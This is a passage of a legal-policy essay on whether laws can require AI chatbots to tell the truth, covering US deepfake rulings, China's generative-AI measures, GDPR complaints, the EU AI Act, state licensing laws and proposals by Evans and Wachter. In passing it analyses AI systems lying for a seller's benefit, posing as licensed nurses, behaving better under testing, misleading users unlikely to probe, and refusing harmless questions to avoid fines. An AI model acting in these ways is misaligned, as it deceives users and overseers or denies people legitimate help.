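AB 2839 applied to the people who posted the material. Mendez struck it down on free-speech grounds later that month in *Kohls v. Bonta* (2025), a case in the U.S. District Court for the Eastern District of California. He accepted that California had a compelling interest. Before the 2024 New Hampshire primary, for example, voters had received calls in a fake version of President Biden's voice urging them not to vote. But the law discriminated by viewpoint, because it prohibited deepfakes likely to harm a candidate while allowing flattering ones. It also didn't require actual injury, and almost anyone who received a video could sue over it, even if it had neither deceived nor depicted them.

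The law exempted parody only if it had a label. Bloomberg Law's *California Parody Labels Law Nixed Because They 'Kill the Joke'* (2025) reports that Mendez found the label requirement to be compelled speech. He suggested that California could instead target false statements about when and where to vote, or let only candidates who were harmed sue.

Mendez also relied on evidence that fact-checking tools could correct deepfakes without censorship. California's expert thought that false videos spread too fast for this to work, while the challengers' expert pointed to the user-written notes on X and to Grok. Grok is a weak example because its corrections can also be wrong, and earlier that same month it had posted the false claim about Campact's state funding.

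Minnesota's deepfake law is still in force, mainly because of one challenger's delay and another's failure to show harm. The law prohibits knowingly spreading deceptive synthetic media to influence an election, within 90 days of the vote according to *X Corp. Takes On Minnesota*. Kohls and a state legislator, Mary Franson, asked for an order blocking it in the case where the judge excluded Jeff Hancock's declaration over its invented citations. Bloomberg Law's *Minnesota Political Deepfake Ban to Stay in Place During Lawsuit* (2026) reports that the Eighth Circuit refused in February because Franson had waited 16 months to ask. Law360's *X Corp. v. Ellison* (2025) reports that the judge in X's separate challenge denied the company an early victory because it had not shown that the law could harm it. None of these rulings decided whether the law violates the First Amendment.

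### Does the First Amendment cover AI output?

Mendez could treat Kohls's video like any other political satire because a person made it and chose to post it. Lawyers disagree about whether the First Amendment applies at all to a sentence that no person chose, such as the one about the surgeon's licence.

Eugene Volokh, Mark Lemley and Peter Henderson argue in *Freedom of Speech and AI Output* (2023) that the First Amendment generally protects what AI systems write. They base this partly on the rights of the companies that build the systems and partly on the rights of the people who read the output, without claiming that a program has rights. In *Lamont v. Postmaster General* (1965), the U.S. Supreme Court struck down a law that made Americans notify the post office before they could receive communist propaganda from abroad. Americans had a right to receive it even if the foreign governments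 that sent it had no constitutional rights. On this view, a user who asks a chatbot about politics has a similar right to the answer.

Peter Salib replies in *AI Outputs Are Not Protected Speech* (2024) that speech requires a speaker with rights who is communicating something. In his view, the model has no rights, the user has only asked a question, and the developer has built a system that can produce almost any sentence, including many the developer has never considered and would reject. He compares the developer to a parent, whose child's remarks do not express the parent's thoughts. Salib accepts that restricting AI output can burden people's ability to listen and create, but thinks judges should review such restrictions less strictly than restrictions on speech itself.

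Fentonmiller, who criticised the FTC's proposal on AI accuracy, takes the developers' side. He cites *Brown v. Entertainment Merchants Association* (2011), which gave video games full protection, and *Moody v. NetChoice* (2024), which treated a platform's choices about what to display as editing. He argues that a developer who steers a model is editing too. This argument works best for one of his own examples, Truthly, a chatbot with an openly Catholic outlook whose answers about doctrine plausibly express its makers' views. It is weaker when a chatbot says whether a particular surgeon still has her licence, because its makers would have no view on that. In *Moody*, Justice Barrett wondered whether a company that leaves the decisions to an AI tool is still expressing anything itself.

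A company that argues in one court that a chatbot's output is the company's own protected speech will find it harder to argue in another court, when sued for libel, that it did not make the statements.

In *Garcia v. Character Technologies* (2025), a federal judge in Florida considered whether a chatbot's output is protected speech. Megan Garcia sued Character Technologies after her 14-year-old son killed himself following months of conversations with a chatbot that played a fictional character. The company asked Judge Anne Conway to dismiss the case on First Amendment grounds. Conway agreed that it could invoke its users' right to receive speech, but she was "not prepared to hold that Character A.I.'s output is speech" at that stage, because the company had not explained why words that a language model strings together should count as speech. Her ruling decided very little, since the company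 could raise the argument again with more evidence. No appeals court reviewed it because the parties agreed to settle in January 2026.

### The argument against a truthfulness statute

Imagine that Congress passed a law saying that no company may offer the public an AI system that makes false statements of fact, with a fine for each one. Opponents would argue as follows:

1. The First Amendment protects AI output.
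2. It protects false statements as well as true ones.
3. A law against false output restricts speech because of its content, so it must pass strict scrutiny.
4. The law would fail strict scrutiny.
5. The law is therefore unconstitutional.

The conclusion follows if the first four statements are true. Each is open to some doubt.

No appellate court has settled whether AI output is protected speech, so a government lawyer could rely on Salib and *Garcia*, and could also argue that an answer about a licence works more like an instrument than an essay. In *Winter v. G.P. Putnam's Sons* (1991), two people became critically ill after trusting a book about wild mushrooms, and the Ninth Circuit refused to hold the publisher liable as if the book were a defective product. But it distinguished books from aeronautical charts, which other courts had treated as products because pilots use them like a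 compass. A patient who looks up her surgeon is using the chatbot rather like a chart, but the imagined law would also cover a student discussing the causes of a war, who is not. I would expect courts to protect at least the student's conversation, if only for the student's sake, and that is enough to put much of the law in danger.

Six justices in *Alvarez* rejected a general First Amendment exception for false statements, but they left many particular exceptions in place, such as liability for carelessly defaming a private person. Breyer reasoned that lies can spare people embarrassment or comfort the sick, and he worried that prosecutors would pick on unpopular people. These reasons for protecting falsehood fit AI imperfectly, since a patient who sincerely asks an AI about a licence gains nothing from a wrong answer.

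In another respect, the imagined law is worse than the Stolen Valor Act because it would punish honest mistakes, while the justices read the act as punishing only deliberate lies. The fines would give companies another reason to make their chatbots refuse harmless questions.

The government would prefer Breyer's test, which is milder than strict scrutiny and was designed for easily verifiable facts. Only two justices adopted it, and the Eighth Circuit would not extend it to political speech. The government could reasonably argue for this test if a law covered only facts in official registers, but not if it covered everything a chatbot says about immigration or vaccines. Congress might also regulate only what a company does before the chatbot answers, for instance by requiring it to test the system. That is less obviously a restriction on content, although a court would look closely at any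 testing requirement that officials could use to punish opinions.

The case for regulating chatbots is stronger than the case for the election laws in Washington and Ohio. Judges in the election cases trusted opponents to correct a lie. Tim Sheldon could answer Rickert's brochure because it was public, but the surgeon can't answer a sentence that a patient reads alone on her phone. Kennedy's proposal to use a public database instead of punishing lies also supports the government's case. Public records help chatbot users only if the company connects the chatbot to them, and a narrow law could require that.

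The imagined law would still fail, because the government would have to decide what is true on every subject people discuss with a chatbot. Fentonmiller recalls that in 2004 the FTC declined to challenge Fox News's slogan "Fair and Balanced". The FTC's chairman said that judging the news was a "task the First Amendment leaves to the American people, not a government agency". All nine justices in *Alvarez* shared some version of this worry about the government judging truth.

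A narrower law would have much better prospects. It might require a company offering a chatbot for choosing doctors to check the official register before stating that a doctor has lost her licence, and to compensate the doctor if it skips the check and the statement is false. A court could use the register to decide whether the statement was true, without relying on any official's opinion. The harm would be of a kind that defamation law already recognises, and the company would be liable only if it had been careless. Such a law would protect doctors and almost nobody else, so a legislature that wanted broad coverage would have to write a separate law for each kind of fact.

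## Accuracy duties already imposed on AI

Several governments already have rules about how accurate AI systems must be, or about what companies may say about them. China came closest to a general duty of truthfulness. In April 2023 its internet regulator proposed requiring everything a public chatbot generated to be true, but it dropped the idea three months later.

### China's draft and the final measures

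Article 4 of China's draft *Measures for the Management of Generative Artificial Intelligence Services* (2023) said that generated content "shall be true and accurate", in DigiChina's translation. The draft made the provider responsible as the producer of the content, even if it only supplied its model to other businesses. After a user reported a false answer, the provider would have had three months to stop the model from generating it again, for instance by retraining. A company that refused to correct a violation, or committed a serious one, would have faced suspension and a fine of 10,000 to 100,000 yuan (about $1,400 to $14,000). The accuracy rule did not mention fault, so the provider of a popular chatbot would have broken it many times a day even if the chatbot rarely erred.

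The final text, the Interim Measures for the Management of Generative AI Services, took effect on 15 August 2023. It requires providers to take effective measures to make generated content more accurate and reliable. Sun and Zeng, in *China’s Interim Measures for the Management of Generative AI Services*, describe this as a move from duties about outcomes to duties about conduct. The draft had also required providers to ensure that their training data was accurate, while the final text requires only effective measures to improve its accuracy. The final text dropped the three-month deadline and the fines, although regulators can still suspend a service or use other laws.

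This is fairly good evidence that an absolute duty was unworkable for the models of 2023. The Chinese government restricts speech far more than the American government does, and the First Amendment doesn't bind it. But it also wanted its AI industry to grow. The final text added articles on encouraging innovation, and Sun and Zeng think that comments from companies such as Baidu, SenseTime and Xiaomi influenced the changes. Outsiders can't easily tell whether the government dropped the absolute duty because nobody could obey it or because obeying it would cost too much.

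A national standard in force since November 2025 treats accuracy much more leniently than forbidden content. CSET's *Cybersecurity Technology* (2026), a translation of the standard, lists 31 risks, including incitement to separatism, discrimination and damage to a person's reputation. Testers must ask the model at least 1,000 questions, and at least 90 percent of the answers must be free of all 31 risks. For accuracy in general, the standard sets no minimum score. The provider must use technical measures to reduce errors, and assessors check this by reading the provider's technical documents.

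Medical information services are a partial exception, because grossly inaccurate content is one of the 31 risks for them. But the question bank needs only 20 questions on that risk, and a service may fail 100 questions out of 1,000, so it could in principle get all 20 wrong and still pass. The standard also measures accuracy against "common scientific knowledge and mainstream perception", which doesn't help determine whether a little-known surgeon is licensed.

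### What Chinese courts have done with the measures

The Hangzhou court that rejected Liang's claim over the invented campus relied partly on Article 4. According to CTILS's *Chinese AI Service Provider Found Not Liable for Generating AI “Hallucinations”* (2026), the court read Article 4 as a duty of conduct, not a guarantee of correct answers. It counted the completed security filings in the company's favour. It also said that services in fields such as health care must meet a higher standard, which would matter for a chatbot that patients use to choose a surgeon.

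Li Xiaoliang, a Nanjing lawyer, did better than Liang in a case much like the surgeon's. 法治日报's *舆论关注“人工智能大模型名誉侵权第一案”* (2026), an analysis from China's *Legal Daily*, recounts that Li searched for his own name on the search engine Baidu in September 2024. Baidu's AI answered that he had been sentenced to three years in prison, beside a photograph of him in his lawyer's robe. Li sent Baidu a legal letter and complained repeatedly through hotlines, but the claim never fully disappeared.

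Baidu argued that hallucinations are unforeseeable and that it should not be liable for the limits of a new technology. The trial and appeal courts both found it at fault. They ordered a written apology but awarded Li no money, reasoning that the technology was young and that Baidu had taken steps to fix the problem. Li had asked for 150,000 yuan in lost earnings, as well as damages for distress. In September 2026 NetEase reported that he had received the apology and that Baidu's AI now seemed to block his name. If so, Baidu used the same crude remedy that ChatGPT users noticed with Brian Hood's name.

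Li had complained before he sued, so the case doesn't settle what a company owes someone who hasn't complained. Zhou Jiahai, an official of the Supreme People's Court, defended the court's rule on ignored notices in remarks reported by CCTV News. He said providers cannot predict, review and intercept every infringing answer in advance, but can act once somebody complains. Some Chinese scholars want more than this, and 法治日报 reports a proposal that AI companies check any claim about crime or illegality against an authoritative database or several independent sources before showing it. Under that proposal, Baidu would have had to check Li's supposed conviction before he knew about the claim.

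### Accuracy in European data protection law

The General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), the European Union's main privacy law, has an accuracy rule that predates chatbots. Under Article 5(1)(d), personal data must be "accurate and, where necessary, kept up to date". The company that controls the data must take "every reasonable step" to erase or correct, without delay, any data that are inaccurate for the purpose for which it uses them. People can also demand a correction or erasure, and the company normally has a month to respond.

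National data protection authorities enforce the rule, with fines of up to €20 million or 4 percent of worldwide turnover, whichever is higher. The surgeon would not have to prove fault to get a correction. But the EU's Court of Justice held in *Deutsche Wohnen* (2023) that an authority must show the company acted intentionally or negligently to impose a fine.

The Austrian privacy group noyb has tried to apply this rule to ChatGPT. In April 2024 it complained to Austria's data protection authority on behalf of a public figure, because ChatGPT had repeatedly given the wrong date of birth for him instead of indicating that it lacked the information. Christakis, in *AI Hallucinations and the GDPR*, presumes that he is noyb's founder, Max Schrems. *OpenAI's ChatGPT targeted in Austrian privacy complaint* (The Star, 2024) reports that, according to noyb, OpenAI refused to correct or erase the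 date and said correction was not possible.

A second complaint, in March 2025, arose after ChatGPT falsely told Arve Hjalmar Holmen, a Norwegian with no criminal record, that he had murdered two of his sons. The answer also contained correct details, such as his home town. Law Society Gazette's *ChatGPT faces lawsuit over false murder claim* reports that noyb asked Norway's authority to order OpenAI to delete the false information and adjust its model, and to fine the company. By then ChatGPT could search the web and had stopped repeating the story, but noyb argued that the falsehood might remain inside the model.

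Regulators have been slow. Austria's authority passed the first complaint to Ireland's because OpenAI's European subsidiary is in Dublin, and the Irish authority was still handling it in March 2025. A similar complaint, filed in Poland by the researcher Lukasz Olejnik in August 2023, was still open when CPO Magazine described it in 2024. None of the three complaints appears to have produced a published decision on accuracy. Italy's authority fined OpenAI €15 million in November 2024, but mainly over parts of the GDPR other than accuracy, such as the legal basis for training on personal data. A court in Rome annulled that decision on 18 March 2026, according to the Cross-Border Data Forum's *Generative AI and GDPR Enforcement in Europe*.

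In May 2024, a task force of European data protection authorities reported that warning users about unreliable answers helps with transparency but does not by itself satisfy the accuracy principle. This is nearly the opposite of Judge Cason's approach in the Walters case. The report is the most useful official answer so far, but it was preliminary and binds no court.

OpenAI's best argument is probably that accuracy depends on the data's purpose. In *Nowak* (2017), the Court of Justice explained that a candidate's wrong answers in a written exam are not inaccurate data, because the script exists to record what the candidate knew. A chatbot company might similarly say that its product exists to generate plausible text. That would be reasonable when the chatbot is writing a thriller, but it is much less convincing when the company offers the chatbot as a way to look things up and a patient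 asks it whether her surgeon has a licence.

The company could also argue that its model contains only billions of numbers, with no entry for the surgeon to correct. But she is complaining about the sentence, which is personal data because it names her, wherever it came from. The company can block the sentence with a filter or make the chatbot consult the register first. The duty to take "every reasonable step" seems to require the company to at least try one of these, even if nobody can edit the model itself.

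The GDPR protects only living people. The publishers who won in Munich could not have used it to protect their company's reputation, and neither could Campact. The GDPR also doesn't cover general facts, such as the correct dose of a drug. A chatbot's wrong answer about the dose may kill someone, but the GDPR doesn't apply because the answer isn't data about a particular person.

### The EU's AI Act

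The AI Act requires accuracy only from systems it classes as high-risk. Under Article 15, their developers must design them to achieve an "appropriate" level of accuracy and must state that level, and how they measured it, in the instructions for use. High-risk systems include certain medical devices and tools for hiring staff, scoring credit or marking exams. National market regulators enforce the rule, and fines can reach €15 million or 3 percent of worldwide turnover. Developers can violate the rule without intending to, although intent or negligence affects the size of the fine.

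Article 15 of the EU AI Act would cover a tool that a hospital uses to screen surgeons applying for jobs, but not a general chatbot that answers a patient's question about one of those surgeons. Developers of general-purpose models have to document how their models work and perform, but the act sets no accuracy level for the models' answers. Wachter and colleagues searched EU law for duties to tell the truth and found few. These mostly bind particular professions or public bodies, and tend to be vague or aspirational.

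Article 15 has had little practical effect so far. The rules for high-risk systems were due to apply from August 2026, but in November 2025 the European Commission proposed delaying them, to as late as December 2027 for uses such as hiring.

### "Truth-seeking" AI for the American government

Executive Order 14319, which President Trump signed in July 2025, allows federal agencies to buy only language models that follow two principles, "truth-seeking" and "ideological neutrality". The first requires models to be "truthful in responding to user prompts seeking factual information or analysis" and to acknowledge uncertainty when reliable information is incomplete or contradictory.

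This looks like the duty that China abandoned, but the order also told the White House budget office to allow for technical limitations. The office's December 2025 guidance relies heavily on paperwork. Vendors must give agencies an acceptable-use policy, documents describing the model and its data, and a way for users to report bad answers. Agencies had until March 2026 to update their purchasing policies.

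Agencies enforce the order through their contracts. If a vendor does not fix a breach within a reasonable time, the agency can end the contract and charge the vendor for the cost of removing the model, without having to prove that the vendor meant to deceive anyone. No agency appears to have publicly cancelled a contract for untruthful output. The order creates no rights for outsiders, so if a chatbot at a federal veterans' hospital falsely told patients that a surgeon had lost her licence, she couldn't sue under the order.

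The government has more freedom as a customer than as a regulator, because a company that dislikes the terms can sell to somebody else. The order is therefore easier to defend under the First Amendment than the hypothetical statute that fines every false answer. But an agency could still call an answer untruthful because it disliked its politics. The FTC's proposal on AI accuracy, which came from a later executive order, raises the same problem for companies that sell nothing to the government.

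### Chatbots that claim a licence

Several American states prohibit the false claim that a chatbot is a licensed professional. California's AB 489, in force since January 2026, bars AI companies from using wording in their advertising or products that implies a licensed human is giving the health advice. Each use is a separate violation, and the boards that license health professionals enforce the law. Oregon prohibits AI systems from using nursing titles. Nevada prohibits companies from presenting AI as able to provide professional mental health care, with penalties of up to $15,000.

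These laws apply directly to the health company whose chatbot plays Anna the nurse. They are much easier to obey than a general duty of truthfulness. No chatbot holds a nursing licence, so the developer knows in advance that "yes, I'm a nurse" is false, and can train the model not to say it or filter it out. California's wording doesn't require proof of intent, which seems fair for a falsehood so easy to foresee.

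Officials can also apply older laws to AI. In August 2025 the Texas attorney general began investigating whether Meta and Character.AI had violated consumer-protection law by deceptively marketing chatbots as mental health tools. Some of those chatbots allegedly claimed to be licensed professionals.

Two New York bills would go further. S 7263 would make companies liable when their chatbots give advice that only a licensed professional may give, even if the companies tell users they are talking to a machine. The other bill, introduced as A 222 and S 5668, would make a business liable if its chatbot gives a user "materially misleading, incorrect, contradictory or harmful information" that causes the user financial loss or other demonstrable harm. A notice that the chatbot isn't human would not protect the business, and the user would not have to prove that the business was careless. Neither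 bill appears to have become law, and any bill that hasn't passed when the legislature's term ends at the close of 2026 must be reintroduced.

The misinformation bill would give Jake Moffatt, the airline passenger who relied on a chatbot's advice about refunds, an easier case than the one he brought in Canada. It would also help a patient who paid more to have her operation elsewhere because of a chatbot's answer. It would not help the surgeon who lost money because of that answer, since she was not the user.

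### What developers say about catastrophic risk

California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, covers statements by AI developers rather than by their models. Companies that train models with more than 10^26 computing operations may not make a "materially false or misleading statement" about catastrophic risk from those models or how they manage it. Catastrophic risk here means a foreseeable chance that the model will contribute to more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or over $1 billion in damage, in a single incident, for example by helping someone build a biological weapon. Developers with annual revenue above $500 million must also publish a safety framework and may not mislead anyone about whether they follow it.

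SB 53 exempts a statement that was made in good faith and was reasonable in the circumstances. If a developer announces that its model gives no meaningful help with biological weapons, and its tests were competent but missed a danger, the exemption applies. If its managers sincerely believed the announcement but had tested nothing, the statement was made in good faith but probably wasn't reasonable. Under *Derry v Peek*, those managers would not be liable for fraud, so SB 53's standard is closer to negligence. Because the law covers misleading statements as well as false ones, a developer could not safely publish two tests that went well and omit eight that didn't.

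Only California's attorney general can seek penalties under SB 53, which depend on the severity of the violation and can reach $1 million per violation. The penalty provision covers only developers with more than $500 million in revenue, so smaller developers that violate the ban face no obvious sanction. In February 2026 the Midas Project, a watchdog group, accused OpenAI of releasing GPT-5.3-Codex without safeguards that its own framework required. OpenAI denied breaking the law. The attorney general does not appear to have brought any public case under SB 53.

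### Result, effort and disclosure

French lawyers distinguish an obligation of result from an obligation of means. A courier has to deliver the parcel, while a surgeon has to operate with proper care but doesn't promise a cure. A chatbot company breaches an obligation of result when it gives a false answer, and an obligation of means when it does too little to prevent false answers. A third kind, the duty of disclosure, concerns what the company tells people about its system.

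| Law | Kind of duty | Can the surgeon use it? |
|---|---|---|
| China's 2023 draft | Result | No, it never took effect |
| China's Interim Measures | Effort | Indirectly, to help show that the company was at fault |
| GDPR accuracy principle | Result, softened by "every reasonable step" | Yes, if the GDPR covers the company |
| AI Act, Article 15 | Effort and disclosure | Only for a high-risk system, such as a hospital's hiring tool |
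| US truth-seeking principle | Result in its wording, largely disclosure in practice | No |
| State laws on posing as a professional | Result, for one fact | No, they protect patients |
| SB 53 | Disclosure | No |

Duties of result have survived where the company knows in advance what the false statement will be, as with Anna the nurse, or where the person it is about points it out. Where any of millions of answers might be wrong in unpredictable ways, legislators have mostly required only effort or disclosure.

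Once the surgeon sends the company an extract from the medical register, the error is no longer unforeseen. In the EU she can then demand a correction. If the company refuses, she can complain to the authority for free or sue for compensation. In China she can notify the company and hold it liable if it doesn't act promptly, though Li's experience suggests she may get an apology but no money.

Neither route helps her with a false statement she hasn't heard about. The GDPR also lets her ask the company for the data it holds on her, but a model with no stored record of her licence can still generate the claim that she lost it when the next patient asks.

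## Proposals for a legal duty of truthfulness

A general duty of truthfulness would cover false statements that nobody has complained about, so it might protect a surgeon who never learns what a chatbot tells her patients. No country appears to have adopted such a duty. The two fullest proposals come from Evans and colleagues, who would penalise falsehoods that an AI system could have avoided, and from Wachter and colleagues, who also object to answers that are incomplete, one-sided or too confident.

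### Negligent falsehoods

Evans and colleagues would ignore intent because they expect the usual deterrents against lying to work poorly on AI. An employee who lies for her company risks being sued and damaging her reputation. A company that wants to tell a million lies needs many people's help, and any of them might go to the press. An AI system has no reputation to protect, and it can tell a million lies without human help.

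Evans and colleagues argue that a lie can do the same harm whether or not the speaker has beliefs. A chatbot trained only to make sales, for example, will learn to choose sentences that sell, whether or not they are true. They call a false statement an AI lie if it is strongly optimised for the speaker's benefit and hardly at all for truth. Because a regulator would struggle to show how a particular statement was produced, they propose a rule against a broader class of false statements that also includes avoidable mistakes.

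A statement is a negligent falsehood if it is unacceptably likely to be false and an AI system should have been able to recognise this. Evaluators would first estimate how likely the statement is to be false, using all the evidence available to them, including any that emerged after it was made. How much risk of falsehood is acceptable depends on the subject and on how confidently the system spoke. The evaluators would then ask whether AI systems at the time of the statement could have spotted the problem, given the information that this system had or should have had. They would not excuse a system for being unusually weak, because companies could then escape liability by deploying weak systems.

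One way to decide whether an AI system's statement is negligent is to have evaluators and a benchmark group of AI systems built to judge accuracy each score it between 0 and 1. The statement is negligent if both scores fall below a set threshold. For example, if the threshold for a flat accusation against a named doctor were 0.9, a chatbot's statement that a named surgeon lost her licence in 2019 would be negligent if both scores were below 0.9.

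| Evidence | Evaluators' score | Benchmark's score | Negligent? |
|---|---|---|---|
| The register shows a valid licence | 0.01 | 0.03 | Yes |
| The register wrongly showed a revocation, since corrected | 0.01 | 0.97 | No |
| The records have burned and witnesses disagree | 0.5 | 0.5 | Yes |

If the records have burned, the surgeon cannot prove the statement false and so loses under *Hepps*. The company would lose under this standard, because its chatbot stated as fact something that had only an even chance of being true.

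"Negligent" is used unusually here because the evaluators examine the statement, whereas a court hearing an ordinary negligence claim examines what the company did. A company that took every customary precaution could still be responsible if other AI systems would have caught the error. But if every hospital chatbot has the same incentive to please, comparing them with one another would excuse them all. Judge Hand saw this danger in *The T. J. Hooper*. Evans and colleagues suggest that evaluators could build their own system for comparison.

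These proposals would hold the developer responsible for failing to build a truthful system, and the deployer for instructing it badly. Neither would be responsible if the system relied on a misleading source that it had good reason to trust. Penalties would rise sharply with the severity of the falsehood.

Before release, a certifier would test the whole system. If an average of one answer in 1,000 contains a negligent falsehood, a test of 1,000 answers has a 37 percent chance of missing the problem, and a test of 3,000 has a 5 percent chance. The system might also behave better in the test than with real users, so after release an adjudicator would rule on answers that people report. Evans and colleagues suggest also searching the first few hundred real conversations, if the users consent, which could find a falsehood that the person it concerns has never heard about.

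Proponents of a strict standard give four reasons why it may have fewer drawbacks for AI than for people. AI systems may become better than people at avoiding falsehoods. Developers may learn to build systems that can't lie even when ordered to. Companies can record a system's statements and check them with software, while doing this to people would require constant surveillance. People also need some freedom to lie, for instance to protect their privacy, and AI systems have a weaker claim to that freedom. The argument about recording is less convincing than the others because conversations with AI also include what users say, which can be very private, such as a patient's questions about her operation.

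### Careless speech

Wachter and colleagues worry less about spectacular inventions than about small errors that only an expert would notice. They define careless speech as an answer to a factual question that an average user would reasonably take as truthful, but that has at least one of several faults. It may:

- contain a false or invented fact;
- rely mainly on one school of thought;
- leave out vital context;
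- give no sign of uncertainty;
- cite no sources;
- cite sources that it isn't based on;
- summarise its sources wrongly.

In December 2023, for example, they asked Microsoft's Bing why Boris Johnson, the former British prime minister, had been indicted. He had never been indicted, but Bing described a scandal and linked to a general article about his and Donald Trump's troubles.

Such an answer immediately misinforms anyone who believes it. Wachter and colleagues think a larger harm builds up slowly, as errors enter public sources that later models learn from. Their example is the Scots-language Wikipedia. An American teenager who didn't speak Scots wrote most of it, using a dictionary to replace English words one by one. When Wachter and colleagues asked ChatGPT to answer in Scots in January 2024, it wrote as though Scots were English in a funny accent. This suggests, but doesn't establish,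 that ChatGPT learned to do so from the Scots Wikipedia.

"Do large language models have a legal duty to tell the truth?" finds large gaps in how EU law deals with careless speech. The AI Act makes companies tell users that they are talking to a chatbot, but that doesn't help anyone judge whether an answer is true. The Digital Services Act requires very large platforms and search engines to reduce disinformation, but this duty doesn't cover a company whose model writes its own answers unless one of those platforms or search engines uses the model.

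The EU's new product liability directive covers software that reaches the market after 9 December 2026, but only for death, injury, damaged property or lost data. A proposed directive on AI liability, which the European Commission abandoned in 2025, would generally have required victims to prove fault and causation.

Human rights law mostly binds governments, but it lets them restrict businesses in the public interest. For example, the EU's Court of Justice has upheld a ban on marketing wine as "easily digestible". Wachter and colleagues think a duty of truthfulness might be justified similarly, though they admit that careless speech is harder to treat as a public interest concern than a threat to health is.

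Wachter and colleagues propose a new legal duty to minimise careless speech, which would apply to providers of both general and specialised language models. A provider would have to align its model with reliable facts, draw on a representative range of sources, and report to public institutions and civil society on how it does this. It would have to consult local groups on contentious subjects, and the public would take part in decisions about how to train and restrict the model. They insist that no single company or government should decide what is true.

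They follow the philosopher Jürgen Habermas in judging a discussion by its procedure, including whether people can take part as equals, raise objections and question each other's claims. They don't propose a vote on the facts, which would treat the most common answer as the true one, a fault they find in language models. The procedural approach suits a question such as why a war began, where a fair answer might present several rival accounts, but it doesn't suit the surgeon's case. If two blogs report that she lost her licence and the medical register shows that she didn't, a chatbot that gives each source equal space will leave the patient in doubt about something the register settles.

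### The argument for a general duty

Despite their differences, the two proposals depend on much the same argument:

1. False statements by AI systems do serious harm.
2. Existing law leaves much of this harm without a remedy.
3. Somebody can judge truth well enough to enforce a duty.
4. Developers can comply at an acceptable cost.
5. The enforcer will not abuse its power.
6. Therefore, the law should impose a general duty of truthfulness on AI companies.

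The conclusion doesn't quite follow even if all five premises are true, because a narrower duty might achieve nearly as much with less risk.

### Harm, and too much trust

Wolf River's cancelled contracts are good evidence for the first premise. But a duty of truthfulness could increase harm by persuading people to stop checking what chatbots tell them. Suppose a chatbot gives false answers to five patients in 100, and one patient in five acts on the answer without checking it. On average, one patient in 100 acts on a false answer. A new duty then cuts the false answers to two in 100, but because the website now displays a certificate, four patients in five act without checking. The average rises to 1.6 patients in 100.

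Evans and colleagues accept that rare, large harms could become more common, but argue that total harm would plausibly still fall and that people can take extra precautions when the stakes are high. Trust also benefits patients in the same example, where the number who safely act on a true answer without checking rises from 19 to about 78 in 100. That benefit is worth the added risk when the question is about a clinic's opening hours, but the risk is far too great when it is about drug doses.

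The slow damage to shared knowledge that worries Wachter and colleagues is harder to establish. They concede that it is hard to measure, so a regulator would struggle to set a fine or tell whether the duty had worked.

### What existing law already covers

Existing law has arguably done more than the two proposals suggested it would. Since Wachter and colleagues published their article, German courts have ordered Google and xAI to stop making false statements about named organisations.

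But most of these remedies are for people and organisations that a false statement describes, or for customers who lose money. If a chatbot invents a university campus and a thousand people each waste ten minutes because of it, the chatbot has defamed nobody, and none of those people has a good reason to sue.

Evans and colleagues doubt that competition will be enough to make AI systems truthful, even though most customers would rather have accurate answers. Customers can't see many of the errors, and some of the benefits of truthful AI go to people other than the buyer. They compare the problem to corruption, which persists in many countries even though most customers would presumably prefer to deal with honest firms.

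### Judging the truth

A developer that trains its model to satisfy an official evaluator also trains it to repeat the evaluator's mistakes. Evans and colleagues mention a public health agency that, in mid-2020, wants its AI to tell people that COVID-19 is airborne. Leading health authorities did not yet accept this, so an evaluator might have marked a true statement as false. A model that lost points for the statement would learn to deny it, and might also learn to play down ventilation to stay consistent. If the evaluator then used that model to help judge other statements, the model would confirm the mistake.

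The main safeguard is to let an AI system say almost anything if it expresses uncertainty. The agency's chatbot could say that the virus seems to be airborne but that most authorities disagree. Many rulings would be provisional, and evaluators could reverse a penalty if new evidence showed that the statement was true. A model could then legally disagree with the authorities, but a company would still have little reason to train it to do so when agreement is safer.

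Evaluators also need to understand a subject at least as well as the system they are judging. In 2021, Evans and colleagues wrote that a group of human experts outperformed AI on almost all questions, but this is no longer true in some fields. An evaluator who can't follow an answer must either penalise it and lose whatever the system knows, or accept it and let the system lie freely. Other AI systems could do the checking, but someone would first have to show that they are trustworthy.

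Evans and colleagues' standard does not cover answers that mislead without stating a falsehood, because they think "misleading" is too vague to enforce. They suggest that users instead ask follow-up questions, which they call truthfulness amplification. For example, the summary of the surgeon's career mentioned an investigation and two lawsuits but not that they came to nothing. The patient could ask the chatbot whether a day's research would change her mind about the surgeon. If it answers no, it has probably stated a falsehood that an evaluator can penalise.

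However, the patient has to think of asking, and the summary gives her no reason to. A certifier could ask such questions automatically after thousands of test answers. This would work less well on a system that recognises when it is being tested, or one that misleads only users who seem unlikely to ask.

### The cost of complying

The easiest way for a company to avoid false statements is to have its chatbot say less. Suppose the company earns one cent from each answer and pays $100 for each false one. It loses money on any answer with more than a 1 in 10,000 chance of being false, so it should refuse even questions that its chatbot gets right 99.9 percent of the time. With a $1 fine it could afford to answer those questions, but $1 would not deter a clinic that earns thousands from a single lie. Evans and colleagues would base penalties on how false a statement is rather than on the harm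 it does, which makes it hard to deter the clinic without also discouraging answers that are very likely true.

Their negligence test helps discourage excessive caution, because a company pays only for errors that an AI system could have caught. They also expect users to abandon chatbots that surround every answer with warnings. A certifier could add to this pressure by counting needless refusals as well as falsehoods, since a chatbot that never answers would make no false statements but would be useless.

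Fiction is easier to accommodate. A chatbot can say that it is about to tell a story, which exempts the story but not a claim it makes a week later. It can also label a lesson for children as simplified. A label would spoil a kind but false remark about a bad haircut, so the chatbot could decline to comment instead. Evans and colleagues would also consider a few supervised exceptions, such as letting undercover police use untruthful AI with a court order.

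Refusals protect secrets only if they are consistent. If a hospital's chatbot is asked whether a surgeon is ill, and it answers "no" when she is healthy but "I can't discuss that" when she is ill, callers will soon learn that a refusal means she is ill.

Role-play is harder, because a user may not know that the chatbot is playing a role. Evans and colleagues suggest that a system allowed to state falsehoods might have to be truthful about when it may do so. Under that rule, the chatbot playing Anna the nurse would have to admit it isn't a nurse when a patient sincerely asks.

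Whether developers can comply depends on how strict the standard is. China dropped its absolute standard, and Evans and colleagues would start with a lenient one and raise it as models improve. Developers' choices do seem to matter. Ren and colleagues compared 27 models and concluded that higher honesty scores probably reflected design and fine-tuning, not just what the models learned in their initial training. But their study measured honesty, and a developer could train away lies more easily than sincere mistakes.

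Enforcement gets harder as more people run their own models, some of them abroad. App stores could admit only certified chatbots. But if certification is expensive and evasion is easy, the duty will mainly burden companies that were already careful.

### Abuse by the enforcer

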